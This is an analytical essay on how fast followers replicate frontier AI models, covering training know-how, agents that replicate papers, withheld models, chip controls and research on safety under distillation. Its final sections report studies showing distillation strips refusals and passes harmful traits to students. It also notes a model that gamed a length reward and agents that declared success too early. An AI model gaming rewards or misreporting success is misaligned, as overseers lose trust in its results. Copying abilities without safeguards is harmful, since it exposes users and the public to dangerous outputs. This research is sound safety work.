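GPT-3 was a language model with 175 billion weights, far larger than OpenAI's previous one. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, by Ben Cottier of Rethink Priorities, traces how other developers caught up. DeepMind had trained a better model, Gopher, by December 2020, but waited another year to publish it. The Korean company Naver was the first to announce a comparable model, in May 2021, and several more developers followed. Nearly all of them changed something, such as the model's size or main language. Cottier thinks they did this partly because a new result attracts more attention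 than a copy. Meta completed the first deliberate copy of GPT-3, OPT-175B, and released it in May 2022.

OPT-175B may not have fully succeeded in replicating GPT-3. It scored about 2% lower on average across 14 benchmarks, but Cottier later accepted that it was probably a significantly weaker model overall.

Meta spent little of the two years building the copy. Cottier estimates that the project took 78 days from its start to the end of training on 6 January 2022. Work would therefore have begun in October 2021, about 17 months after OpenAI published GPT-3. Meta had trained other language models in the meantime, so it may have gained useful practice during some of that wait. It released the model four months after training ended.

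Cottier's report for Rethink Priorities gives different reasons for the delay at different developers. Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and chips, but they hadn't realised how useful a model like GPT-3 would be, or how predictably models improve as they get larger. Cottier guesses that GPT-3's publication sped up their work by six months, with a range of one to 18 months.

For everyone else, compute was the main obstacle, followed by expertise. EleutherAI, an independent research group, set out to copy GPT-3 but could not get enough chips and stopped at a model with 20 billion weights. In a typical project, compute cost about 16 times as much as salaries. This understates how much expertise matters, because the right people can be hard to find at any salary.

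Cottier also estimated that, with a total compute budget of about $2 million, only the top three to seven labs had the staff and hardware to replicate GPT-3. With $10 million, a developer could afford more failed attempts, so it would need only about four people with a combined two years of experience in training models of at least a billion weights. On these rough figures, a fivefold increase in compute makes up for having a competent team instead of an elite one.

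Waiting also made replication cheaper. Cottier estimates that total compute, including experiments, cost $49 million for GPT-3 and $6 million for OPT-175B. GPT-3 had a core team of 25 people, and OPT-175B had 11. Newer chips explain much of the saving, but published insights and free software for large-scale training also helped.

### AlphaFold 2 and o1

The small academic team in Epoch AI's AlphaFold 2 example could not have outspent Google DeepMind, so a large budget was evidently not essential. Like the laser builders, the team could tell how far it still had to go, because it could check its predictions against protein structures that laboratories had already measured. But it only came close to matching AlphaFold 2, and missing know-how may explain the remaining gap.

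DeepSeek had some of what it needed to build a model like o1 before OpenAI released o1. Early in 2024, DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that has a model try a problem several times and compares each attempt with the others. By the end of the year, it also had a strong base model. OpenAI kept its recipe and most of o1's reasoning secret, but the release showed that large-scale reinforcement learning was worth the money.

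R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. OpenAI's project had existed since at least November 2023, when outsiders knew it only as Q*, so R1 came at least 14 months after work on o1 began. DeepSeek seems to have needed a smaller budget than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. DeepSeek may have got some of the know-how it lacked from American models' outputs, if the American agencies are right that it trained R1 on them.

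In all these cases, a skilled follower needed at most about seven months once it was seriously trying. But the sample over-represents followers that succeeded. Cottier also looked at PanGu-α, a Chinese model with 200 billion weights whose developers stopped training too early to get the full benefit of its size. They may have run out of time or money, or hit a technical problem they could not solve, and an outsider cannot tell which.

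### What went wrong in training

Tunstall says in *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that matter in training a model never reach the final paper. Some developers have published such details. In *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B*, Meta AI announced that it was releasing its team's notes, including a day-by-day logbook, so that other researchers could build on them.

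Zhang, Roller and colleagues (2022) report in *OPT* that they largely copied GPT-3's published settings to reduce the risk of instability, but several times the loss still shot up instead of falling. They found they could recover by going back to an earlier saved version of the model and lowering the learning rate, which controls how strongly each step changes the weights.

They also had to choose which version of the model to restart from. They noticed that two internal measurements tended to go wrong at the same time as the loss, and began restarting only from points where both looked healthy. A newer version of the training software helped, but when they tried a simpler training algorithm, the model soon stopped improving and they switched back. They could take a learning rate from GPT-3's paper, but they had to work out these emergency changes during the run.

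Hardware failures forced Meta's team to restart the training of OPT-175B manually at least 35 times in two months and replace more than 100 machines. Using the chips' reported speed, the reference page *OPT-175B* calculates that they spent only 52% to 59% of that time training. By 2024 Meta had automated much of this work. When it trained the largest Llama 3 model on about 16 times as many chips, there were 419 failures in 54 days, and software handled 99% of the recoveries.

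Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes a much smaller project, SmolLM3, whose 3 billion weights took nearly a month to train on 384 chips. Training slowed sharply within hours of launch because the shared storage was too full to hold all 24 terabytes of data and kept moving files out and fetching them back. The team copied the data onto each machine's own drives and kept a spare machine loaded with the same data in case one failed. The problem had not appeared in the small trial runs because they used less data.

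A later problem was harder to see because the loss was still falling normally. After a trillion tokens, the model was doing worse on benchmarks than an older model little more than half its size had done at the same stage. The team had split the model across pairs of chips, and both chips in each pair were using the same random numbers to set their starting weights. A change of one or two lines fixed the bug, but the team had to start the run again.

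Hugging Face found the cause within a day of noticing the poor scores because it had saved versions of the older model for comparison and had already tested almost every other part of the system. A newcomer might have finished the run without realising that anything was wrong. This sort of experience consists partly of old results, which take compute to produce. According to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, experiments and debugging for SmolLM3 took over 160,000 chip-hours, more than half as many as the final run.

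*Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) describes a different problem in post-training. SmolLM3 had a mode meant for brief answers, but longer reasoning earned more reward during reinforcement learning in mathematics, so the model learned to reason at length in that mode too. A penalty for overlong answers solved the problem.

Once someone has published such a fix, others can use it quickly. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher reproduced the core stages of post-training on a single machine within weeks, mainly by following SmolLM3's recipe. This is the company's own account and is weak evidence about work at the frontier. Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) presents lessons from real runs for people who know supercomputers but may be new to language models.

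### Knowledge that a test run can recover

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Papers Don't Tell You*, apply Collins's three kinds of tacit knowledge to machine-learning papers. They start with an AI agent that has to write the code for a paper, and ask what else it needs to make each decision correctly:

- Relational knowledge covers decisions it can make once it also has the cited papers and their code.
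- Somatic knowledge covers those it can make only after running its own code and seeing the results.
- Collective knowledge covers those that also require code and test runs from many related papers.

Their system, PaperRepro, has a step for each kind. It first works out which parts of the cited code it can reuse or adapt. Then it runs the program and repairs it repeatedly. Finally it consults a set of lessons that it collected earlier by reproducing groups of similar papers. Li and colleagues tested it on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning, measuring the result as

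gap = difference between the official and reproduced scores ÷ the larger of the two

PaperRepro's average gap was 10.0%, compared with 34.7% for the best earlier system using the same language model. The researchers also removed one step at a time:

| Version | Gap, recommendation | Gap, time series |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 10.8% | 9.9% |
| Without the relational step | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Without the collective step | 36.9% | 38.7% |
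| Without the somatic step | 49.6% | 52.3% |

Running the code made the biggest difference. Part of that difference came from ordinary debugging, because a program that doesn't run scores zero, which is a gap of 100%.

Only the first category, relational knowledge, fits Collins's definitions well. Collins uses "somatic knowledge" to mean bodily skill, whereas an agent that reads an error message is doing an experiment and can write down the answer once it has it. The mismatch is greater for collective knowledge, which Collins thinks nobody can put fully into words, but PaperRepro stored its lessons as text, and they improved the results of other language models too. Nearly everything the system recovered was relational by his definition, because somebody could have explained it but hadn't.

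The definition partly guarantees this. Li and colleagues count a decision as tacit only if the agent can eventually get it right from code and test runs, so anything the agent can't learn that way is left out. Some of what is left out may lie in the remaining 10% gap. Test runs were also cheap in these fields, but using them to find a mistake that shows up only after a trillion tokens would be very expensive.

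### AI agents that replicate papers

Followers may soon be able to leave much of this work to AI. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested four AI agents on 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, an agent had to reproduce one central result within a fixed compute budget. The best agent in each category succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and weights, 27% of those without weights and 15% of those without code.

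None of the four models was among the strongest of 2026, so these figures are probably well below what a follower could achieve now. Agents have almost mastered CORE-Bench, an older test in which they rerun code that is known to work. In one long effort that Salunkhe and colleagues cite, people reproduced 162 of 255 papers (64%) without the original code, though the papers and the standard of success were different.

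Failed attempts used only 29% of their budget on average, so lack of compute was rarely the problem. The most common mistake was to write the whole method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. The agents gave up or declared success too early, much as the Glasgow physicists had been tempted to accept a reading after a single morning.

Training can improve this sort of judgement. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026), in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, hid a results figure in each of many papers and gave an agent an hour and a fraction of one chip to reproduce it. That was often too little for the full experiment, so the agent had to design a smaller one that still tested the claim. They used reinforcement learning to train Faraday, a model with 27 billion weights that delegates programming to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Faraday did better than GPT-5.5 alone and Claude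 Opus 4.8 on 60% of tasks from scientific fields outside its training. An AI judge scored the work, but human experts also preferred Faraday's work in cases where the judge rated it higher.

Faraday used GPT-5.5 as its programmer, so its improvement over GPT-5.5 came from better direction. If a small model can learn some judgement from published papers, Dhavala's argument that judgement will protect leaders looks weaker. However, directing an hour-long experiment is very different from deciding whether to stop a run that has already cost millions of dollars.

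### What people bring with them

Hiring experienced engineers is quicker than relearning what they know, and a follower may need only a few. The two years of combined experience in Cottier's estimate could come from two engineers who had each spent a year on large models. Hugging Face thinks that two or three people with enough compute could now pre-train a model like Llama 3, though other stages need more people. It also argues that teams learn mainly by training models, so a team that trains one every quarter will improve much faster than a team that trains one a year.

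A safety researcher who works outside the big AI companies but often talks to their staff guessed that access to one company's private information would be about as useful to him as seeing everything semi-public about AI, including rumours, 2.5 months early. The median answer from company employees he asked was similar. This informal poll covered information useful for making AI safe, and he thought technical secrets about algorithms were the least important part of that information, so a training engineer might give a higher figure. Knowing what a company has found also helps a follower less than having run the experiments.

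Records of staff moves don't yet show how much time hiring saves. People who had built GPT-3 at OpenAI helped found Anthropic in 2021, and one outside guess is that they privately matched GPT-3 within about six months. DeepMind took about as long without them. Meta hired many researchers from its rivals in 2025 and has a lot of compute, but its Muse Spark 1.1 was still about seven months behind the frontier in July 2026. It might have been further behind without the new staff.

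Staff moves are also unlikely to be the main reason Chinese followers stay close. Epoch AI says the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions remain there. Some knowledge must still spread through researchers who return and conversations, but DeepSeek and Moonshot seem to have built most of their teams' skill at home.

### Which know-how slows a skilled follower

An experienced team probably loses days or weeks to each faulty setting or software bug, and less once someone has published the fix. Keeping thousands of chips running is a bigger barrier for newcomers, but they can hire people who know how, use software that automates the work, or pay for more failed attempts. Companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot already have this skill, so the barrier should add little to their lag.

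The cases of AlphaFold 2 and R1 suggest that even skilled followers need four to seven months after the public demonstration of a new kind of training to get a similar result, including the time to train the model. If a training run takes three months, as Ho supposes, one to four months remain for working out the method and fixing what goes wrong. Followers that have already started on the same idea need less time. After GPT-3, the longest delay was the time capable companies took to decide that such a model was worth building. That delay should be shorter now that they watch one another's releases closely.

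These estimates are least reliable for the large-scale reinforcement learning used to train the best models of 2026. Followers can buy some of the practice environments it needs, but nobody has measured how long a skilled team takes to rebuild a leader's full collection.

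## What happens to the lag when leaders withhold models or speed up

All the AI replications described so far started from something the leader had published or put on sale. Once OpenAI released o1-preview, for example, DeepSeek could query it and compare its own model's scores with o1-preview's. The measured lags of four to seven months come from the same conditions, so they may be a poor guide to a period when leaders withhold their best models.

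### What a follower would lose

If a leader withheld its best model, a follower could not train on that model's answers. It could still train on answers from older closed models and open-weight models, but those would not include examples of the newest skills. If distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold, the follower would lose part of that saving.

A follower would also lose the proof that the result is possible if the leader kept its model secret. After GPT-3, capable companies took longer to decide that such a model was worth building than to build one, and they can't be persuaded by a result they haven't heard of. Followers also use a released model as a target. By running it on their own tests, their engineers learn where their model is worse and which changes reduce the difference.

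A leader can reveal that a capability is possible without releasing the model that has it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had a model that performed at gold-medal level on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Rivals knew about the result, but Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, expected the model to stay unreleased for months.

### How much leaders already withhold

According to Delaney and Acharya, companies test and refine the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini internally for months before release. The two expect companies to withhold more as models get better at research, because selling such a model gives competitors the same research help. Google already had a coding assistant, trained on its proprietary data, that only its staff could use.

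Some of the strongest models of 2026 were not on general sale. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI's September list of ECI scores does not include it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace, but that the acceleration is clear when internal models are included.

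A company that withholds its best model gives up revenue that could pay for chips. The model also becomes more attractive to thieves, because rivals can't buy access to anything as good. Delaney and Acharya mention a hacker who got into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and a US government employee who accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025.

### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

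A lag in months says how old the follower's level is. How far ahead the leader has moved since then depends on the pace of progress:

gap in points = points gained per year × lag in months ÷ 12

| Pace of the frontier | Gap at a 4-month lag | Gap at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 6 ECI points a year (models before reasoning) | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 14 points a year (since September 2024) | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 28 points a year (if the pace doubled) | 9.3 | 16.3 |

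GPT-5.2 and Claude Fable 5, which came out six months apart, differ by about nine points. A follower could therefore stay four months behind while the gap in ability doubled.

Whether the lag changes depends on who speeds up, so it matters a great deal whether the cause of an acceleration stays inside one company. Suppose a follower starts four months behind and keeps improving by 14 points a year, while the leader speeds up to 28. After a year, the follower is almost 19 points and eight months behind. If the follower also speeds up and keeps the gap at 4.7 points, its lag falls to two months.

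### Evidence that Anthropic has sped up

In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study of such an acceleration. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

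Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

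METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably influenced its start in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. But AI cannot yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, and much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers.

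Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential details that might help competitors move faster. If that was the real reason, Anthropic thinks rivals could benefit even from measurements of its progress, without the methods behind them. This fits the erosion view, although a company preparing to go public may have other reasons for secrecy.

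The acceleration may have begun some time ago. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

Doubling the pace of progress takes a much larger speed-up of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much larger. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted evidence. If training compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast to double the growth of effective compute. Finding better methods takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally,

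rate of improvement ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

With the same experiment compute, labour then has to rise four to nine times, the square of two to three. The easy ideas also run out sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now has to multiply labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve.

In a more cautious calculation in July, METR (2026) found that coding agents alone had made researchers more than twice as productive, provided that each line of code is worth as much as before. METR based this lower limit on the amount of code Anthropic's contributors merged per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024.

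### What helps followers keep up

The same square-root formula applies to followers. If AI multiplies everyone's research labour by ten, everyone's methods improve about 3.2 times as fast, and the leader gains no advantage. But AI labour requires chips, so a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute can run about a tenth as many copies of the same model. The follower also has to wait for a good model to become available.

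Followers kept pace with the frontier up to the summer of 2026. On Epoch AI's September scores, Moonshot's best score rose 9.1 points between 27 January (Kimi K2.5) and 16 July (Kimi K3), while the frontier rose 7.4. These dates favour Moonshot because both are its own release dates. The period also ends before the autumn models came out, when a speed-up by the leaders would have had more effect.

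Open-weight releases also help every other follower, since any developer with enough compute can start from the best one. They can spread abilities that leaders tried to restrict. Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which GLM-5.3 broke into six recent versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It worked out the attacks from security fixes that had not yet reached users. Such attacks previously took a lot of time and expertise, or special access to a leading model. The method did not work on Chrome.

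Stewart (2026) reported in the October issue of Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, that the price of a given level of AI performance is dropping faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology. This should let many more developers match last year's abilities. It helps less with catching a leader who is still improving, because cheaper computing lowers the leader's costs too.

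### Chips and the compute gap late in 2026

About 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues' November figures. These shares are based on where chips are located, not who uses them, and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Trade data suggest that smugglers have moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

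The US already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but the ban did not cover remote access. On 19 November 2026 a new rule came into force to close this gap, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) sets out the main changes:

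- Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau and certain other countries.
- They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. American companies there are exempt if they meet reporting requirements.
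- The first restriction does not apply to computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

Enforcement may matter as much as the wording of the rules. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Treasury secretary accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to protect relations with China.

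A rough calculation suggests that cutting China off from all new chips for a year could add nearly five months to the lag. The amount of computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If American capacity grew that much while China got no new chips, the ratio would rise from seven to about 18. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that increase equals nearly five months of growth. The real effect should be smaller, because China makes its own chips and some smuggling will continue.

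Anson Ho of Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, and quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, as saying that it may be widening. Chip limits and withheld models would also reinforce each other. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, that distillation appeals to developers short of compute because they can reuse the result of one expensive query. A developer that lost access to both the chips and the models it distills from could not make up for its lack of compute this way.

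### A forecast in four parts

The time a follower needs has four parts: waiting until it can see the result, working out how to get it, training a model and releasing it. The count starts when the leader's model first exists inside the company. Every number below is an assumption.

| Part | Open access | Withheld model |
|---|---|---|
| Until the result is visible | 3 months (assumed) | 6 months (assumed) |
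| Working out how | 2 months (assumed) | 4 months (assumed) |
| Training | 3 months (assumed) | 4 months (assumed) |
| Release | 1 month (assumed) | 1 month (assumed) |
| Total | 9 months | 15 months |
| Gap at 14 points a year | 10.5 points | 17.5 points |
| Gap at 28 points a year | 21 points | 35 points |

With open access, Ho assumes three months for training, and the two months for working out the method fall within the one to four months that past cases suggest. Subtracting the leader's own three months before release gives a lag of six months between releases. This matches the measurements only because the assumptions were chosen to fit them.

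The estimates in the second column have less evidence behind them. The six months until a result becomes visible is based on assuming that news leaks through staff and gossip about twice as fast as it did from the firms Mansfield studied. Working out the method takes longer without a target, and training takes longer because the follower has to produce practice data that a teacher model would have supplied.

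Changing one assumption at a time shows which parts matter most:

- If AI tools halve the time needed to work out the method, the totals fall to 8 and 13 months.
- If a follower has half as many chips and training takes twice as long, they rise to 12 and 19 months.
- If the leader announces its result at once but never releases the model, the second total falls to 9 months, the same as with open access.

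On these numbers, hiding the result delays followers as much as losing access to the model does. The lag also could not be measured in the usual way because there would be no release date to count from, so a follower that released a comparable model after 15 months would look like the leader.

Mythos Preview is a partial test of the forecast, because Anthropic announced it but restricted access. In that case, the forecast is that a follower catches up in nine months. Zhipu released GLM-5.3, which is also strong at hacking, less than five months after the announcement. However, GLM-5.3 may not have fully matched Mythos Preview, and Zhipu had probably started earlier. Followers also had a public model to test against, because OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which had unusually large gains at hacking too, within weeks of Anthropic's announcement.

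A single leader therefore can't delay followers much by withholding a model if its closest rivals keep selling theirs. In early 2026 the leading American companies were only about two months apart. If one of them withheld a model and another released an equally capable one two months after the first would have, followers would see the result after five months instead of three, and would again have a model to distill and a target to aim for. With the other open-access numbers unchanged, they would catch up after 11 months, two months later than if the leader had released its model. The leader would gain the full six months only if its rivals withheld their models too.

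## Whether safe behaviour survives distillation

A developer that trains its model on a leading model's answers can copy the abilities without the safeguards. Its prompts mostly request code and worked reasoning, which don't normally trigger refusals, so the training data contains few of them. Developers who keep only correct answers, as DeepSeek did for the models it distilled from R1, also discard any refusals.

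Some safeguards are separate from the teacher's weights. A leader may run filters that block dangerous requests or check the model's answers before a customer sees them. The student learns only from the text that gets through, so whoever runs the student has to build new filters.

The student may also have had its own safeguards before distillation, since many developers start from a model already trained to refuse harmful requests. Further training can weaken those refusals even when every example is harmless. Researchers therefore have to compare the distilled student with both its teacher and the original model it was trained from.

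### Students trained on harmless tasks

In *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs*, Jahan and Sun (2025) copied a medical model, Meditron-7B, using only its answers. They sent it 48,000 questions from public medical datasets and trained Llama 3 8B, a general model from Meta, on 25,000 of the replies. The training cost about $12. They then gave 50 harmful medical requests to Meditron-7B, the original Llama model and the newly trained copy, and used a safety classifier to label each reply.

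| Model | Answered instead of refusing | Reply labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Meditron-7B (teacher) | 14% | 66% |
| Llama 3 8B before training | 78% | 46% |
| Student | 94% | 86% |

The teacher, Meditron, refused far more often than the untrained model, yet the classifier flagged more of Meditron's replies. This is possible because the first column counts substantive answers, while the second counts all replies with harmful content, including refusals. Meditron gave only 7 substantive answers but 33 unsafe replies, so at least 26 replies counted as both refusals and unsafe. Jahan and Sun don't explain the overlap, but their examples suggest a reason. When they asked how to fake an illness, Meditron replied that it was possible but unethical. That reply gives no instructions, but a strict classifier might still flag it for going along with the question. By contrast, the untrained model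 tried to answer 39 requests, but the classifier found nothing harmful in at least 16 of those answers.

Jahan and Sun conclude that skills transfer but safety does not. Their experiment is a weak test of that, because the untrained model already answered most harmful requests and the teacher, Meditron, was not very safe either. The student also wasn't a close copy of Meditron, and on one measure of similarity in meaning it was further from Meditron than the untrained model was. The experiment does show that training on harmless medical questions made replies to harmful ones less safe. On a larger set of 5,000 machine-written requests, 65% of the student's replies were unsafe, compared with 49% of the teacher's and 48% of the untrained model's.

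In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) used students that refused more harmful requests before distillation. They distilled three models of 7 to 9 billion weights into smaller models from the same families, using about 15,000 harmless instructions. For comparison, they also trained the students on the dataset's own answers without a teacher. The table shows the share of harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, that each student answered harmfully.

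| Student | Before | Trained without a teacher | Distilled | Distilled without chat markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12% | 23% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 12% | 13% | 20% | 14% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 18% | 32% | 31% | 18% |

Distillation made all three student models less safe, but so did training without a teacher. For Qwen, both reduced safety by about the same amount. Some of the loss therefore comes from further training of any kind, and would probably have happened even with data written by people.

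The last column concerns the markers that tell a chat model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. Students distilled without these markers kept more of their refusals but improved less at following instructions. Budathoki and colleagues think the student's format matters most, but their own check suggests that the combination of teacher and student formats matters more. On another safety test, Gemma's rate of harmful answers rose from 16% to 51% when both teacher and student used the markers, but only to 18% when the student alone did.

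Other kinds of safe behaviour can improve or worsen after distillation. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights with ordinary chat models from which such models can be made. One test put people's private details in the prompt, along with three examples of refusing to reveal them, and then asked for the details. The chat models leaked them in 22.36% of cases and the distilled models in 5.12%. But stereotyped replies rose from 5% to 11%, and refusals of harmless moral questions rose from under 1% to 32%.

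Some of the gain in privacy may therefore come from the distilled models refusing more often in general. This can't explain all of it, because they were less likely than the chat models to decline questions about events after their training data ended, which they should have declined.

Kini and colleagues also tested models they labelled "supervised fine-tuning". One of these, a later version of s1, is also a distilled student because it learned from another model's reasoning. In this group, leaks in the same privacy test rose to 83%. Privacy protection can evidently improve or get much worse when a model learns from a teacher, depending on the teacher, the data and the training method.

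### Training on refusals

If students lose refusals because the teacher was never given prompts it would refuse, the obvious remedy is to include such prompts. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its replies to about 28,000 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages and trained three students on those replies. They then tested the students on 3,150 other prompts, some in languages the training had not covered.

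| Model | Unsafe replies before | Unsafe replies after |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini (teacher) | 3.1% | – |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

All three student models gave more unsafe replies after training on the safer model's answers, though Llama's increase was not statistically significant. They also got worse at school mathematics. Larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 percentage points.

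Zhang and colleagues suggest that the students forgot earlier training and magnified the teacher's few mistakes. They also blame the training data. Another model classed only 57% of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and a third as "boundary" answers, which discuss a sensitive subject carefully without giving harmful help. A small student may learn from these to engage with such subjects without learning where the teacher stops. When the researchers removed the boundary answers, the damage shrank or reversed, and two of the models ended up giving fewer unsafe replies.

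*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) transferred refusals much better. The teacher was the student's own base model, modified while running by adding a direction in its internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. This made it refuse every request, including harmless ones. The student then wrote replies to only 100 harmful prompts, and training moved its probabilities towards the teacher's for just the 50 tokens most closely linked to refusing.

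Across seven safety tests, the average share of harmful requests that succeeded fell from 4.59% to 1.48% for Qwen 2.5 7B, while its general abilities hardly changed. For Llama 3 8B the share fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%. The method needs the teacher's probabilities and internal activity, so a follower could not use it to copy refusals from a closed model, but could use it on its own model without the leader's help.

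A stronger teacher model doesn't necessarily produce a safer student. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) describes students that learned from other models' reasoning about safety. Their safety varied with the teacher, but not in proportion to the teacher's size or ability.

The same teacher can also make a student more or less safe, depending on what the student's developer asks the teacher for. In *DART*, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to judge when a question requires recognising real differences between groups of people. Distillation made Llama 3 8B much more accurate, but some of its explanations became more harmful. The researchers then asked the same teacher for safer explanations in those cases and trained the student on them, which cut the number of such cases by 72.6%. By their description, they found the cases among the test questions,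 so some of the improvement may have come from training on those questions.

### Traits that pass through unrelated answers

A student can also acquire traits that its training data never mention. Cloud and colleagues described this in 2025 and named it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which they told a teacher model, for example, that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. A student trained only on the numbers sometimes became fond of cats too.

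Harmful tendencies can spread in the same way. König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, measured how much of a teacher's loss of safety reaches the student. They weakened the teacher's refusals by altering its internal activity, then had it answer 1,000 harmless prompts. They trained a copy of the original model on these answers and a control copy on answers from the unaltered teacher. The share that passed on is

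transfer ratio = (student's rate − control student's rate) ÷ (weakened teacher's rate − original teacher's rate)

where each rate is the percentage of 100 harmful requests that got an unsafe reply. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the strongest alteration gave

(60 − 6) ÷ (92 − 4) = 0.61

After training on the teacher's answers to harmless questions, the student showed about three-fifths of the teacher's loss of safety. For Llama 2 7B the ratio reached only 0.32, and almost none of the loss transferred at first. When the weakened Llama teacher gave unsafe replies to 45% of requests, its student did so for only 5%.

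The topic of the training data affects how much of a teacher model's harmful behaviour its student picks up. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give bad advice or misleading criticism, then used them as teachers for copies of the original model. The teachers gave harmful answers to 83% of the test questions, compared with 7% for the original model. The table shows the rates for the students.

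| What the student learned from | Harmless questions on many subjects | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 58% | 26% |
| The teacher's scores for the student's own answers | 67% | 25% |
| The teacher's full probabilities | 72% | 32% |

Training on mathematics passed on much less of the harmful behaviour, even though the researchers used about six times as many examples. It still made the student models several times more harmful than the original model.

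Distillation can also restore safe behaviour. Askin and colleagues took models that had learned to misbehave and trained them on harmless questions with a well-behaved teacher, which made them almost as safe as they had been originally. The researchers suggest this worked so well because the models had received extensive safety training earlier. *On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) proposes a similar repair, in which the original model is the teacher for harmful requests and the damaged model is the teacher for the specialised tasks it has learned.

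### Whether the models must share a starting point

In König and Askin's experiments, the teacher and student began as the same model. A follower that pre-trains its own model doesn't share a starting model with a closed rival, so subliminal learning would affect the follower's model only if traits can pass between models that began differently.

There is a theoretical reason to expect that traits unrelated to the training data can't pass between models with different starting weights. If two models start with the same weights, training one on the other's outputs moves its weights towards the other's, and it can pick up such traits in the process. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary, because otherwise the student would not link the same patterns in the data to the same traits. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*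 (2026) found that the signals for these traits carried over between two related OLMo models but not between model families.

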